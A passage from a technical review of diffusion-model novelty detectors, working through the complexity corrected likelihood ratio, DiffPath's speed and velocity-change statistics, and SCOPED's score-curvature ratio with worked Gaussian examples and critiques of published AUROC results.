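The loss ranks the two sets correctly when the inliers are the plainer set. When FashionMNIST's clothing images are the inliers, the digits have a lower loss at low noise, but the order reverses as the noise grows and the object's shape matters more. We would expect this from the patch example.

The order never reverses for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, probably because house numbers are plain at a coarse scale too, often little more than a few areas of colour, and CIFAR-10 is too varied for the network to favour a particular layout. FashionMNIST is much less varied, so digits match its coarse shapes poorly.

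Other experiments gave the same result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) added noise to images, denoised them in a single step and measured the squared-error distance to the originals, which ranks images at a given timestep just as the loss does. The distances were smaller for SVHN than for the CIFAR-10 inliers. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the same measure separated the datasets poorly at every noise level they tried. A perceptual distance, which compares the features a pretrained network extracts from the two images, did better on both pairs except at very low noise. Part of the weakness therefore comes from comparing images pixel by pixel.

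### The complexity corrected likelihood ratio

Goodier and Campbell wanted to keep the information in the high-noise terms while cancelling the effect of complexity. They choose a threshold k between 0 and T and average the loss over the timesteps up to k:

L^{<k} = (1/k) · Σ w(t) · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖₁, with w(t) = 0.5 + t/T

The double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute errors, which replaces the squared error in both training and testing. Goodier and Campbell chose it because they wanted a model that stays close to its training data, and earlier work had found that absolute error makes training more stable and generated images less varied. The weight rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and averages 1 over all timesteps. High-noise terms therefore count for more, whereas the true bound gives its largest weights to low-noise terms.

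The complexity corrected likelihood ratio is

CCLR = L^{<k} − L^{<T}

This quantity is a difference of log-likelihood estimates, and so the logarithm of a ratio. It should be low for outliers. It is based on earlier detectors that divide the likelihood by that of a second model, trained to capture only background statistics. Here the low-noise terms replace the second model, so one network is enough.

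For a small example, take four timesteps with t/T = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which have weights of 0.625, 0.875, 1.125 and 1.375, and set k = T/2. The absolute errors per pixel are invented:

| | Errors, from low to high noise | L^{<k} | L^{<T} | CCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (inlier) | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.061 |
| Digit (outlier) | 0.20, 0.12, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.126 | −0.011 |

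The full loss L^{<T} is lower for the digit than for the clothing, so a detector that treats high loss as a sign of novelty would wrongly rank the digit as more familiar. The ratio ranks them correctly.

Since L^{<T} includes the terms up to k, the definition simplifies to

CCLR = (1 − k/T) · (average loss up to k − average loss beyond k)

An image therefore looks familiar if its loss is much higher at low noise than at high noise. The ratio does more than cancel the effect of complexity, because extra detail raises the low-noise loss and makes an image look more familiar. It could fail when the outliers are more complex than the inliers, as with SVHN inliers and CIFAR-10 outliers, unless the outliers' high-noise loss rises even more. Goodier and Campbell report no results for such pairs.

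A related correction shows that the risk is real. Serrà and colleagues proposed subtracting an image's compressed size from its negative log likelihood. When Heng and colleagues applied this to diffusion models, the AUROC was 0.921 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but 0.080 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. Choi and colleagues list 0.870 and 0.973 for the same correction, so the failure may depend on the implementation.

An identity in Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), *EigenScore*, indicates what an ideal correction would subtract. Applied to outliers, it states that their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the inliers equals

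∫ (error of the inlier denoiser − error of an outlier denoiser) · σ^(−3) dσ

Both denoisers are ideal, and both errors are averages over outlier images. The difference is never negative, even for images so plain that both errors are small. A detector has no outlier denoiser, so it needs another way to estimate how easy an image is to denoise. The low-noise loss provides a rough estimate.

Goodier and Campbell tested the ratio on 1,000 random images from each test set:

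| Novelty score | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss L^{<T} | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| CCLR, k = T/2 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| CCLR, k = T/3 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| CCLR, k = T/5 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| CCLR, k = T/10 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| CCLR, k = T/20 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

The threshold made little difference, which helps because a designer has to choose it without examples of outliers. The ratio separated digits from clothing perfectly at most thresholds, while the best MSMA result on that pair was 0.826. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the ratio did slightly worse than the 0.992 reached by the best detectors that repair a damaged image. Neither is a near pair, so the results don't show whether the ratio can detect new content in images of similar style and complexity.

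The published algorithm uses 100 evenly spaced timesteps for the full loss. It then repeats this pass T/k times to get enough samples at low noise, which takes 300 model calls per image in total at k = T/2 and 2,100 at k = T/20. It combines the repeated losses with a log-sum-exp (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials) instead of the average in the formula. If the repeated losses are similar, this adds nearly the same constant for every image and hardly affects the ranking.

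### Conflicting results for the full bound

The AUROC of 0.941 for the full loss on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is surprising, since other papers found that likelihood fails on this pair:

| Source | What the detector computes | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodier and Campbell | Absolute errors with weight 0.5 + t/T | 0.941 | – |
| Heng and colleagues | Likelihood bound, from standard public code | 0.091 | 0.990 |
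| Choi and colleagues | Diffusion likelihood | 0.180 | 0.974 |
| Javid and colleagues | Negative log likelihood | 0.545 | 0.635 |

The weights differ greatly between the first two rows, but they can't explain the gap. In Goodier and Campbell's curves, the CIFAR-10 inliers have a higher average loss than the house numbers at every timestep, so any set of positive weights would give the inliers the higher average total. If a high loss counted as novel, the AUROC should then be well below 0.5. The switch from squared to absolute errors is not a good explanation either, because Goodier and Campbell used absolute errors throughout.

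The most likely explanation is that the test counted a low loss as novel, the opposite of the usual direction. That would match the sign of L^{<k} in the ratio, where low values also indicate an outlier. In the usual direction, 0.941 would become 0.059, close to the 0.091 of Heng and colleagues, who state that a higher value of their statistic means a more familiar image. The paper doesn't confirm this reading. If it is right, the ratio's improvement over the full loss, from 0.059 to 0.964, is far larger than in the published comparison.

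The same reversal would turn the AUROC of 0.784 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST into 0.216. This is plausible, since likelihood from another kind of model had an AUROC of 0.089 on that pair. But the two loss curves cross, so they don't show which should have the larger total.

A result from Dauncey and colleagues also suggests that the direction is what matters, since a statistic can separate two datasets well and still rank them in the wrong order. They applied the two-sided typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, which flags both high and low values, to a single term of the bound. The test had an AUROC of 0.901 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, even though their diffusion model, like the others, gave SVHN the higher likelihoods.

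Reversing the test would only change Javid and colleagues' AUROC from 0.545 to 0.455, so it can't explain their result. The sample size can't explain it either, because with their 500 test images from each set, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of only about 0.02. Their denoisers use a different training framework, EDM, but their own measurements with these denoisers show lower errors for SVHN than for the CIFAR-10 inliers. A likelihood built from such errors should give an AUROC well below 0.5.

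The compression correction, which subtracts the compressed size, changed their AUROC by at most 0.02 on each of their twelve dataset pairs, whereas for Heng and colleagues it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.091 to 0.921. The likelihood estimates in the 2026 comparison may have varied so much from image to image that the compressed size hardly mattered, or the two quantities may have been in different units. Either explanation would suggest a problem with this baseline, but the cause is unknown.

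### Which single terms are useful

Computing the full bound takes a lot of computation, so Dauncey and colleagues asked whether one term could replace it. Their main experiments use L_0, the term with the least noise, and a follow-up compares terms at timesteps from 1 to 512. They estimated each term with a single draw of noise and found that five draws brought little or no improvement.

They built two detectors on these terms: the two-sided test and one that uses parameter gradients. A parameter gradient describes how adjusting the network's weights would change an image's log likelihood, whereas the score describes how adjusting the image would change it. By the end of training, the gradients for familiar images should be small because the weights already suit them, while those for unfamiliar images should be larger.

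The plain length of this gradient is a poor measure because a few layers with large gradients dominate it. Suppose a network has two weights with typical gradients of 100 and 1, and an outlier has gradients of 100 and 5. The length is 100.0 for a typical input and 100.1 for the outlier. Dividing each gradient by its typical size first gives lengths of 1.4 and 5.1.

The Fisher information metric does this rescaling in general, and also accounts for correlations between weights:

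‖g‖²_F = gᵀ F⁻¹ g, with F = E[g gᵀ]

Here g is the parameter gradient, and the average in F is over images that the model generates. F has one row and one column per weight, so for a flow model with 44 million weights it would take up about 7,700 terabytes.

Dauncey and colleagues therefore looked for an approximation. In the small blocks of F that they could compute, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others, so they treat F as a multiple of the identity matrix within each layer and ignore correlations between layers. The detector then works as follows:

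1. Compute one term of the bound for an image and backpropagate to get the gradient for every layer. Their diffusion model has 276 layers.
2. Take the logarithm of the squared gradient length in each layer.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each of these values on held-out inliers.
4. For a new image, add up the log densities of its 276 values. A low total means novel.

In theory, the parameter gradient has an advantage over the likelihood because it doesn't depend on how the data are encoded. A change of coordinates adds an amount to the log likelihood that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it disappears from the gradient. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value changed their log likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, whereas the log-likelihood gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was only about 1.1 bits.

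The gradients helped only slightly on average. Over 20 dataset pairs, with L_0 and single images, their average AUROC was 0.726, compared with 0.704 for the two-sided test. The results varied widely between pairs. On CelebA vs CIFAR-10, the gradients scored 0.964 and the two-sided test 0.697, but on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the gradients scored 0.557 and the two-sided test 0.901. Dauncey and colleagues trained these diffusion models for only ten epochs, so better models might give different results.

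For the comparison of timesteps, the detectors judged five images from the same source at a time, which is an easier task. These are the averages over the 20 pairs:

| Timestep | Two-sided test | Parameter gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.879 |
| 8 | 0.842 | 0.880 |
| 64 | 0.849 | 0.867 |
| 512 | 0.819 | 0.772 |

Low-noise terms were the most useful for the gradients, and the two-sided test worked best at t = 32. This need not contradict Goodier and Campbell, who regard the low-noise terms as the ones that complexity distorts most, because a two-sided test also flags images whose loss is unusually low, so a difference in complexity helps it. But it can miss unfamiliar images of ordinary complexity. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, its AUROC at t = 8 was only 0.344, which means that the losses of the faces tended to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of the CIFAR-10 test images.

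### Recent uses of errors at several timesteps

Newer papers still use the loss at individual timesteps, mostly as a baseline or as one part of a larger detector. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares its density-based method with the diffusion loss at timesteps 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, where 1 is the most noise. The comparison uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as inlier sets and shows how the choice of timestep affects both methods. Dauncey and colleagues got their best results at the low-noise end of the range.

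Javid and colleagues use the denoising error at timesteps 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 as one of the two parts of DUO. At each timestep, they subtract the inliers' mean error and divide by the inliers' standard deviation, then add up the results across timesteps. This prevents the timesteps with the largest errors from dominating the total, and it requires no example outliers.

But opposite deviations can cancel in such a sum. Suppose inliers have a mean error of 500 with a standard deviation of 100 at low noise, and a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 5 at higher noise. A plain outlier image with errors of 150 and 65 is 3.5 standard deviations too low at low noise and 3 too high at higher noise. The sum is −0.5, which looks ordinary. Fitting a calibration model to the two errors as a pair, as MSMA does with score norms, would show that both values are unusual. DUO instead adds feature sensitivity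 as a second signal and has an AUROC of 0.986 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN.

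## The speed and bending of the path from image to noise

Score norms and denoising errors treat each noise level separately. A diffusion model also defines a continuous, deterministic curve from an image to Gaussian noise, called the probability-flow path. DiffPath, a detector by Heng and colleagues, follows an image along this path and measures how fast it moves and how much its velocity changes.

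### The probability-flow equation

The equation is simplest for the noised image divided by √ᾱ_t:

x̄ = x_t/√ᾱ_t = x_0 + γ · ε, with γ = σ_t/√ᾱ_t

With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, γ rises from 0.01 at t = 1 to 1.23 at t = 300 and about 157 at t = 1,000.

Noise scatters each single image at random, but the density p of all the images spreads smoothly, like heat:

∂p/∂γ = γ∇²p = ∇·(p · γ∇log p)

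A crowd of points that moves with velocity v changes its density at the rate −∇·(p · v). The two rates agree if v = −γ∇log p, so points that move with this velocity have the correct density at every noise level, although no noise acts on them. Multiplying the score of x̄ by −γ gives the noise prediction, so the equation of motion is

dx̄/dγ = ε_θ(x_t, t)

The more common form uses time, with β_t = −d(log ᾱ_t)/dt:

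dx_t/dt = −½β_t · [x_t + ∇log p_t(x_t)]

*GENIE* (Dockhorn, Vahdat and Kreis, 2022) derives the short form by a change of variables. Dividing x by √ᾱ_t cancels the first term in the brackets and leaves dx̄/dt = β_t · ε_θ/(2σ_t√ᾱ_t). Since dγ/dt = β_t/(2σ_t√ᾱ_t), it follows that dx̄/dγ = ε_θ. Heng and colleagues take the short form from *GENIE* but misprint γ, with ᾱ_t² instead of ᾱ_t in the numerator under the root.

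*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) rewrites the velocity in terms of the denoised image x̂_0:

ε_θ = (x̄ − x̂_0)/γ

At every moment, the image moves directly away from its denoised version, at a speed equal to the distance between them divided by the noise level. MSMA records the same quantity but always evaluates it at the clean image, while DiffPath evaluates it at points along the path.

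### DDIM inversion

A computer has to follow the path in finite steps. The usual method comes from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, whose title gives it the name DDIM. A step from timestep t to timestep s has two parts:

1. Denoise the image: x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ)/√ᾱ_t.
2. Put the same predicted noise back at the new level: x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + σ_s · ε_θ.

Dividing the second line by √ᾱ_s and inserting the first gives

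x̄_s = x̄_t + (γ_s − γ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation. It treats the velocity as constant during each step. Image generators run the steps from noise to image, and DDIM inversion runs them in reverse.

In the single-pixel example from the first section, a noised pixel of 1 had a noise prediction of 0.6 and a denoised value of 0.8. A step to √ᾱ_s = 0.6 and σ_s = 0.8 moves the pixel to 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.96, an error of 0.04. On the exact path the pixel would stay at 1, because the score is −x_t and the two terms in the time-based equation cancel.

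The errors add up for real images. Song and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 test images to noise and back. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps in each direction, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. An error of 0.014 means a typical pixel was off by about 12% of the full range. DiffPath normally uses 10 steps, so it follows the path only roughly.

### The two DiffPath statistics

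The first statistic adds up the squared speeds along the path, and the second adds up the squared changes in velocity:

- speed: √(Σ_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²)
- change of velocity: √(Σ_t ‖∂_t ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²)

Heng and colleagues estimate the derivative in the second line by subtracting successive noise predictions and dividing by the step length. Both statistics therefore need only the ten model calls of the inversion. The calibration model is a kernel density estimate.

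For example, an image of two pixels might have noise predictions of (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8) at three successive steps. The squared speeds are 0.25, 1 and 1, so the first statistic is 1.5. With steps of length 1, the velocity changes by (0.3, 0.4) and then not at all, so the second statistic is 0.5. If the middle prediction were (0.8, 0.6) instead, the speeds would be the same, but the second statistic would rise to 0.61 because the velocity changes direction.

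The network does not have to be trained on the inlier set. Heng and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and got an AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN of 0.856 using the speed and 0.965 using the change of velocity. The likelihood bound of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had scored 0.091. The six-number version of DiffPath, described below, also scores 0.856 with the same network on the same pair, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

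### What the divergence theorem supports

Heng and colleagues justify the speed statistic with a theorem about two distributions, φ and ψ, that the same process turns into Gaussian noise. Let ε_φ and ε_ψ be the ideal noise predictions for each. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean distributions is then a weighted sum over all noise levels of the average squared difference between these predictions:

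KL(φ‖ψ) = ½ ∫ (g²/σ_t²) · E‖ε_φ − ε_ψ‖² dt

Here g² is the rate at which the process adds noise variance, which equals β_t for these models, and the average is over noised samples of φ. The paper mistakenly prints the weight as g²/σ_t instead of g²/σ_t². *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song, Murray and colleagues, 2021) proved the underlying result, in which the weight on the squared difference between the two *scores* is g². Rewriting the scores as noise predictions adds a factor of 1/σ_t². The proof by Heng and colleagues has one factor of 1/σ_t from the velocity and another from converting the scores, but its last line includes only one.

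A calculation with two Gaussians, N(a, I) and N(0, I), confirms the correction. Their divergence is ‖a‖²/2. With g² = 2, the noised means are e^(−t)a and 0, and the noise predictions differ by σ_t · e^(−t)a. With the weight g²/σ_t², the integral is ‖a‖² ∫ e^(−2t) dt = ‖a‖²/2, which matches the divergence. The printed weight gives ‖a‖²/3 instead.

The misprint doesn't affect the detector, which weights every step equally. But equal weights are also far from those in the theorem. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the correct weight is about 100 times as large at t = 1 as at t = 300.

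A bigger problem is that the theorem is about the length of a difference, ‖ε_φ − ε_ψ‖, whereas the detector compares the lengths ‖ε_φ‖ and ‖ε_ψ‖, which can be equal even when the vectors differ greatly. The theorem also requires the ideal prediction for each distribution, but the detector has one network for both. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that the formula changes even when a single learned score only approximates the right one. It then includes the score of the density that the learned path produces, which takes a lot of computation to calculate.

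Heng and colleagues acknowledge the second gap. In the slides for their conference talk, they say the key insight is that a single model can approximate the scores of several distributions. Their evidence is that networks trained on ImageNet or CelebA carry images from other data sets to something that looks like Gaussian noise, though traces of the original image sometimes remain visible.

### A Gaussian example, with numbers

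To show that the statistics should grow with the distance between distributions, Heng and colleagues work through the case of N(a, I), which they take from Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*. With g² = 2, the noised data follow N(e^(−t)a, I) and the score is −(x_t − e^(−t)a). Inserting this into the time-based equation gives dx_t/dt = −e^(−t)a, and therefore

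x_t = z + e^(−t)a, with z = x_0 − a

The first and second derivatives both have length e^(−t)‖a‖. Heng and colleagues conclude from this that both statistics separate two such distributions better the farther apart their means are.

But the detector computes the noise prediction, σ_t · (x_t − e^(−t)a) = σ_t · z, rather than dx_t/dt. Since z is a standard normal array in d dimensions, its length is close to √d, so the speed the detector measures is about σ_t√d whatever the mean a is.

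The result is different if the network stays fixed while the data change. Suppose the network has learned N(0, I). Its noise prediction is σ_t · x_t, and the image never moves from x_0, as with the single pixel above. For data from N(a, I), the speed is then about σ_t · √(d + ‖a‖²). The table gives the speeds at σ_t = 0.6 for d = 3,072 and a mean of 0.5 in every pixel, so that ‖a‖ = 27.7:

| Data | Speed with the data's own model | Speed with a fixed N(0, I) model |
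|---|---|---|
| N(0, I) | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| N(a, I) | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| N(−a, I) | 33.3 | 37.2 |

The speeds within each set have a standard deviation of less than 0.5, so the fixed model easily separates the shifted data from the unshifted data. It can do this because its scores are wrong for the shifted data. If one network could supply the correct scores for every distribution, as the slides suggest, the speed would be useless in this example.

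The fixed model can't separate N(a, I) from N(−a, I), although the divergence between them is 2‖a‖² = 1,536, four times that between N(a, I) and N(0, I). For a smaller shift, with ‖a‖ = 5, the speed rises by only 0.4%. Ranking images by speed then separates N(a, I) from N(0, I) with an AUROC of about 0.59, while a test that used the direction of a could reach 0.9998.

The second statistic adds no information here. Between two steps, the fixed model's prediction changes by x_0 times the change in σ_t, so both statistics are proportional to ‖x_0‖ and rank images in the same order. The improvement from 0.856 to 0.965 on real images must come from structure that a round Gaussian lacks.

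### Acceleration and bending

Heng and colleagues call the second statistic the curvature of the path. In geometry, curvature measures how quickly a curve changes direction, but a second derivative also responds to changes of speed. In the Gaussian example, x_t = z + e^(−t)a slows down as it moves along a straight line. Its curvature is therefore zero, but its second derivative has length e^(−t)‖a‖, which is 22.2 in the numerical case at e^(−t) = 0.8.

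Real paths do bend. Suppose the data have two independent pixels with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.01, and an image starts one standard deviation from the mean in both, at (1, 0.1). The exact path is

x̄ = (√(1 + γ²), √(0.01 + γ²))

At γ = 0.1, the velocity is (0.10, 0.71), almost entirely in the direction in which the data are thin. At γ = 1 it is (0.71, 1.00), and for very large γ it approaches (1, 1), so the path turns from about 82° to 45°. Whether a path bends depends on the coordinates as well as the image. Before division by √ᾱ_t, this same path is straight, because the first pixel stays at 1 while the second rises from 0.1 to 1.

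Other researchers have measured the true curvature of the paths diffusion models follow when generating images. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) projects these paths into three dimensions and finds them nearly straight for about 80% of the sampling process. Their curvature develops similarly across models and generation conditions. *On the Trajectory Regularity of ODE-based Diffusion Sampling* (2024) had already reported that the paths stay close to a plane and have similar shapes whatever image they produce. *LEAP* (2026) partly explains this by proving that, for data modelled as a mixture, the details of the mixture affect the path only within a low-dimensional subspace, and everything outside the subspace is rescaled by a common factor.

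These results suggest that true curvature is a weak signal of content, but they only concern images that the model generated itself. An unfamiliar image might follow a less regular path.

Heng and colleagues also describe the path as an optimal transport path, and its derivatives as properties of that path. Optimal transport assigns each image an end point in the noise so as to minimize the average squared distance between the two. Khrulkov and colleagues proved that the probability-flow path leads to the same end points if the data are Gaussian, and found this very nearly true in numerical experiments on other distributions, although they cite a counterexample. Their result concerns only the end points, and their plots show strongly curved routes to them, even for some simple two-dimensional data. The result also assumes that the path is defined by a model of the same data, so it doesn't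 cover CIFAR-10 images on a path defined by an ImageNet network.

### What the second statistic measures

The symbol ∂_t in the definition stands for a partial derivative: the change in the network's output when the timestep changes and the image stays the same. The calculation does something else. It subtracts ε_θ(x_t, t) from the prediction at the next point of the path, where both the timestep and the image have changed, so it approximates the total derivative. Dockhorn and colleagues write this out as

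dε_θ/dγ = J·ε_θ/√(1 + γ²) − γ·J·x_t/(1 + γ²) + (∂ε_θ/∂t)·(dt/dγ)

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the noise prediction with respect to the image. Heng and colleagues say that they compute only the last term and leave the full derivative to future work, but their subtraction already includes all three. Their slides do write dε/dt.

The total and partial derivatives with respect to time can behave quite differently. For N(a, I) under its own model, at e^(−t) = 0.8, the total derivative is 1.07z and the partial derivative is 1.07z + 0.48a, so only the partial derivative depends on the mean.

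The total derivative has a simple interpretation. Differentiating ε_θ = (x̄ − x̂_0)/γ along the path gives

dε_θ/dγ = −(1/γ) · dx̂_0/dγ

The velocity changes only when the denoised image, which is the network's guess at the clean image, changes. If that guess stayed the same throughout, the path would run straight away from it at constant speed. The second statistic therefore measures how much the guess changes as it loses first fine detail and then coarse shapes to increasing noise. The guess changes a lot at every stage for a photograph of a dog in grass, but less at low noise for a house number on a plain wall, which has little fine detail. This would explain why the statistic separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN so well, and it suggests that the separation depends more on detail than on subject.

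Ten steps give only a coarse estimate of a derivative. In a two-dimensional test case with an exactly known score, Dockhorn and colleagues found that estimating it by subtracting neighbouring predictions was especially inaccurate at low noise, where the score is most complex. Automatic differentiation would avoid the error, but Heng and colleagues rejected it because it would double the computation and need much more memory.

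### Six numbers that keep the sign

Squaring discards signs, so if the network's prediction for −x is exactly the negative of its prediction for x, the two images follow mirror-image paths and have identical statistics. Heng and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the inlier set and its photographic negatives, made by reversing the sign of every pixel, as outliers. The second statistic had an AUROC of 0.500.

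Their remedy is to add up signed powers:

⟨v⟩_p = Σ_i v_i^p

For v = (1, −2), the sums for p = 1, 2 and 3 are −1, 5 and −7. For (−1, 2) they are 1, 5 and 7, so the sums of odd powers differ in sign between the two vectors. The larger version of the detector, DiffPath-6D, computes these three sums for the noise prediction and three more for its change. It adds each up over the path and fits a Gaussian mixture to the resulting six numbers. The version with only the second statistic is DiffPath-1D. On the negatives, DiffPath-6D had an AUROC of 0.994.

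In the Gaussian example, the sum of first powers is enough to distinguish N(a, I) from N(−a, I) when a is 0.5 in every pixel. At σ_t = 0.6, the fixed model's noise prediction adds up to about 922 for the first distribution and about −922 for the second, with a standard deviation of 33. But if a is a chessboard pattern, with 0.5 in half of the pixels and −0.5 in the other half, then −a has the same pixel values in different places. All six numbers then have exactly the same distribution for both Gaussians, because the sums don't depend on where in the image a value occurs. A trained network does respond to the arrangement of pixels, so for real images the six numbers carry some information about it.

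DiffPath-6D does better than DiffPath-1D on average over the twelve dataset pairs, but not on all of them. The table compares the two with networks trained on ImageNet and on CelebA:

| Inliers vs outliers | 1D, ImageNet | 6D, ImageNet | 1D, CelebA | 6D, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.965 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.394 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.685 | 0.841 | 0.688 | 0.923 |
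| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.986 | 0.964 | 0.690 | 0.979 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.666 | 1.000 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.931 |

The single number does better than the larger set of numbers on five pairs with the ImageNet network and on two with the CelebA network. All of these pairs include SVHN, whose house numbers are the plainest images in the comparison. That fits the idea that the change of velocity mostly reflects how much detail an image has. The single number scores 0.394 on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, which means it ranks the two sets in the wrong order, as the two-sided test of Dauncey and colleagues did. The one-number version also uses a different calibration model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra numbers.

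### How closely the detector must follow the path

If the statistics owe their power to the derivatives of the path, then shorter steps, which approximate these derivatives better, ought to help. Heng and colleagues varied the number of steps for DiffPath-6D with the CelebA network:

| Steps | Average of twelve pairs | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | SVHN vs CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
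| 5 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.939 | 0.897 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.831 | 0.996 |

The average falls only slightly. Individual pairs change more, by up to 0.10 in either direction. The network has 4,000 timesteps, so five steps skip about 800 at a time, and a difference over such a gap no longer estimates the derivative at any one point. It still measures how much the denoised image changes between two very different noise levels, and that seems to be enough. Heng and colleagues suggest that combining several statistics makes the derivative's accuracy less important, but they leave the question open.

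The later detector in *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does not use the path. It adds noise directly to the image at ten levels, using the same noise array each time, and computes the two sums of squares from the network's noise predictions. With a network trained on CelebA, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.937 over the same twelve pairs, compared with 0.931 for DiffPath-6D. The detector also judges new images by their distance to about 100 selected inliers instead of with a Gaussian mixture, so the two methods differ in more than the path.

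Li and colleagues also tested which of the six numbers matter, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN as inlier sets. The two sums of squares had an average AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.874 for all six numbers together. The first powers alone had 0.606 and the third powers 0.655. The signed sums therefore help detect photographic negatives, an artificial case, but may make detection worse in other cases. Heng and colleagues did not test the two sums of squares as a pair, so their results don't contradict this.

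The figures in *Geometry over Density* need some caution because they don't all agree. For CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, for example, the main results give an AUROC of 0.547, but a discussion of the same twelve tests gives 0.774.

The paper's explanation is also doubtful. Li and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images have larger sums because the network's scores are unreliable for them. But the network is fixed, so an image has the same sums whichever set counts as familiar. If house numbers (SVHN) have larger sums than CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-10 is the inlier set, they still do when the roles are swapped, and the outliers then have the smaller sums. In the paper's own measurements, the sum of squared noise predictions averages 4.21 for CIFAR-10, 3.87 for SVHN and 5.62 for CelebA, in rescaled units. House numbers have the lowest average, so if they stand out as outliers, it is because their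 values are too small.

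## The curvature of the log density around an input

Heng and colleagues called the second DiffPath statistic the curvature of the path. Two later detectors, SCOPED and EigenScore, instead measure the curvature of the log density, which is the rate at which the score changes as the input changes. This curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, ∇² log p, with one row and one column for each of the D values in an image. A third detector, DUO, extends the idea to the inside of the network.

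Neither kind of curvature implies the other. If the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, an image stays where it is on its way to noise, as the single pixel did, so its path has no curvature. The log density still curves downwards, with a second derivative of −1 in every direction. Barkley and colleagues nevertheless group DiffPath and SCOPED together as methods based on curvature.

### The identity behind SCOPED

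For a single pixel with density p, the score is s = p′/p. Integration by parts gives

∫ p · s′ dx = [p · s] − ∫ p′ · s dx = −∫ p · s² dx

The term in brackets vanishes because p · s equals p′, which goes to zero far from the data. Adding up the same result for all D directions gives

E‖s‖² = E[−tr ∇² log p]

where the average is over samples from p. On average, then, the squared length of the score equals the total downward curvature. Barkley and colleagues turn the two sides into a ratio that they compute for each input:

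T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / (−tr ∇² log p(x))

They expect T to be close to 1 for familiar inputs. Suppose that x consists of D independent values with mean 0 and variance σ². The score is −x/σ², its squared length is ‖x‖²/σ⁴ and the trace is −D/σ², so

T(x) = ‖x‖² / (Dσ²)

With D = 3,072 and σ = 1, familiar inputs have a mean ratio of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.026. The grey image has a ratio of 0 and the over-contrasted image of length 70 has a ratio of 1.60, so both stand out. The array with a single entry of 55.4 has a ratio of about 1, so it goes undetected. Since the curvature is the same everywhere in this example, T is the squared score norm rescaled.

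The ratio T differs from the norm when the curvature varies. For a slightly noisy image near a surface of intrinsic dimension d, σ²‖s‖² is about D − d, which is why the norm reflects complexity. But −σ² · tr ∇² log p is also D − d, so an ideal network would give a ratio of about 1 for both plain and detailed images. If the image is at distance r from the surface, the numerator grows by r²/σ² and the denominator stays the same. With d = 100, r = 1 and σ = 0.01, the ratio is about 4.4. In theory, therefore, T removes the effect of complexity but still reflects distance from the surface.

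### From averages to single inputs

The identity equates two averages, so the two quantities can differ widely at a single familiar input. For a single standard normal pixel, T is x², and the ratio is below 0.46 for half of all samples and above 2.7 for one in ten.

In high dimensions, the ratio settles near 1 only if many directions contribute similar amounts. Suppose that 3,071 directions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 0.0001. The low-variance direction contributes 10,000 to the curvature, and the others contribute 3,071 in total. An ordinary sample can then have a ratio of about 0.23 if it lies at the mean in the low-variance direction, or about 3.3 if it lies two standard deviations away.

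The thin direction also makes T much less sensitive to the others. Moving an input ten standard deviations along one wide direction adds only 100 to the numerator, which raises T by less than 0.01. In photographs, the wide directions are mostly brightness and large shapes, and the thin ones are mostly fine detail. At low noise, T should therefore respond far more to detail than to layout.

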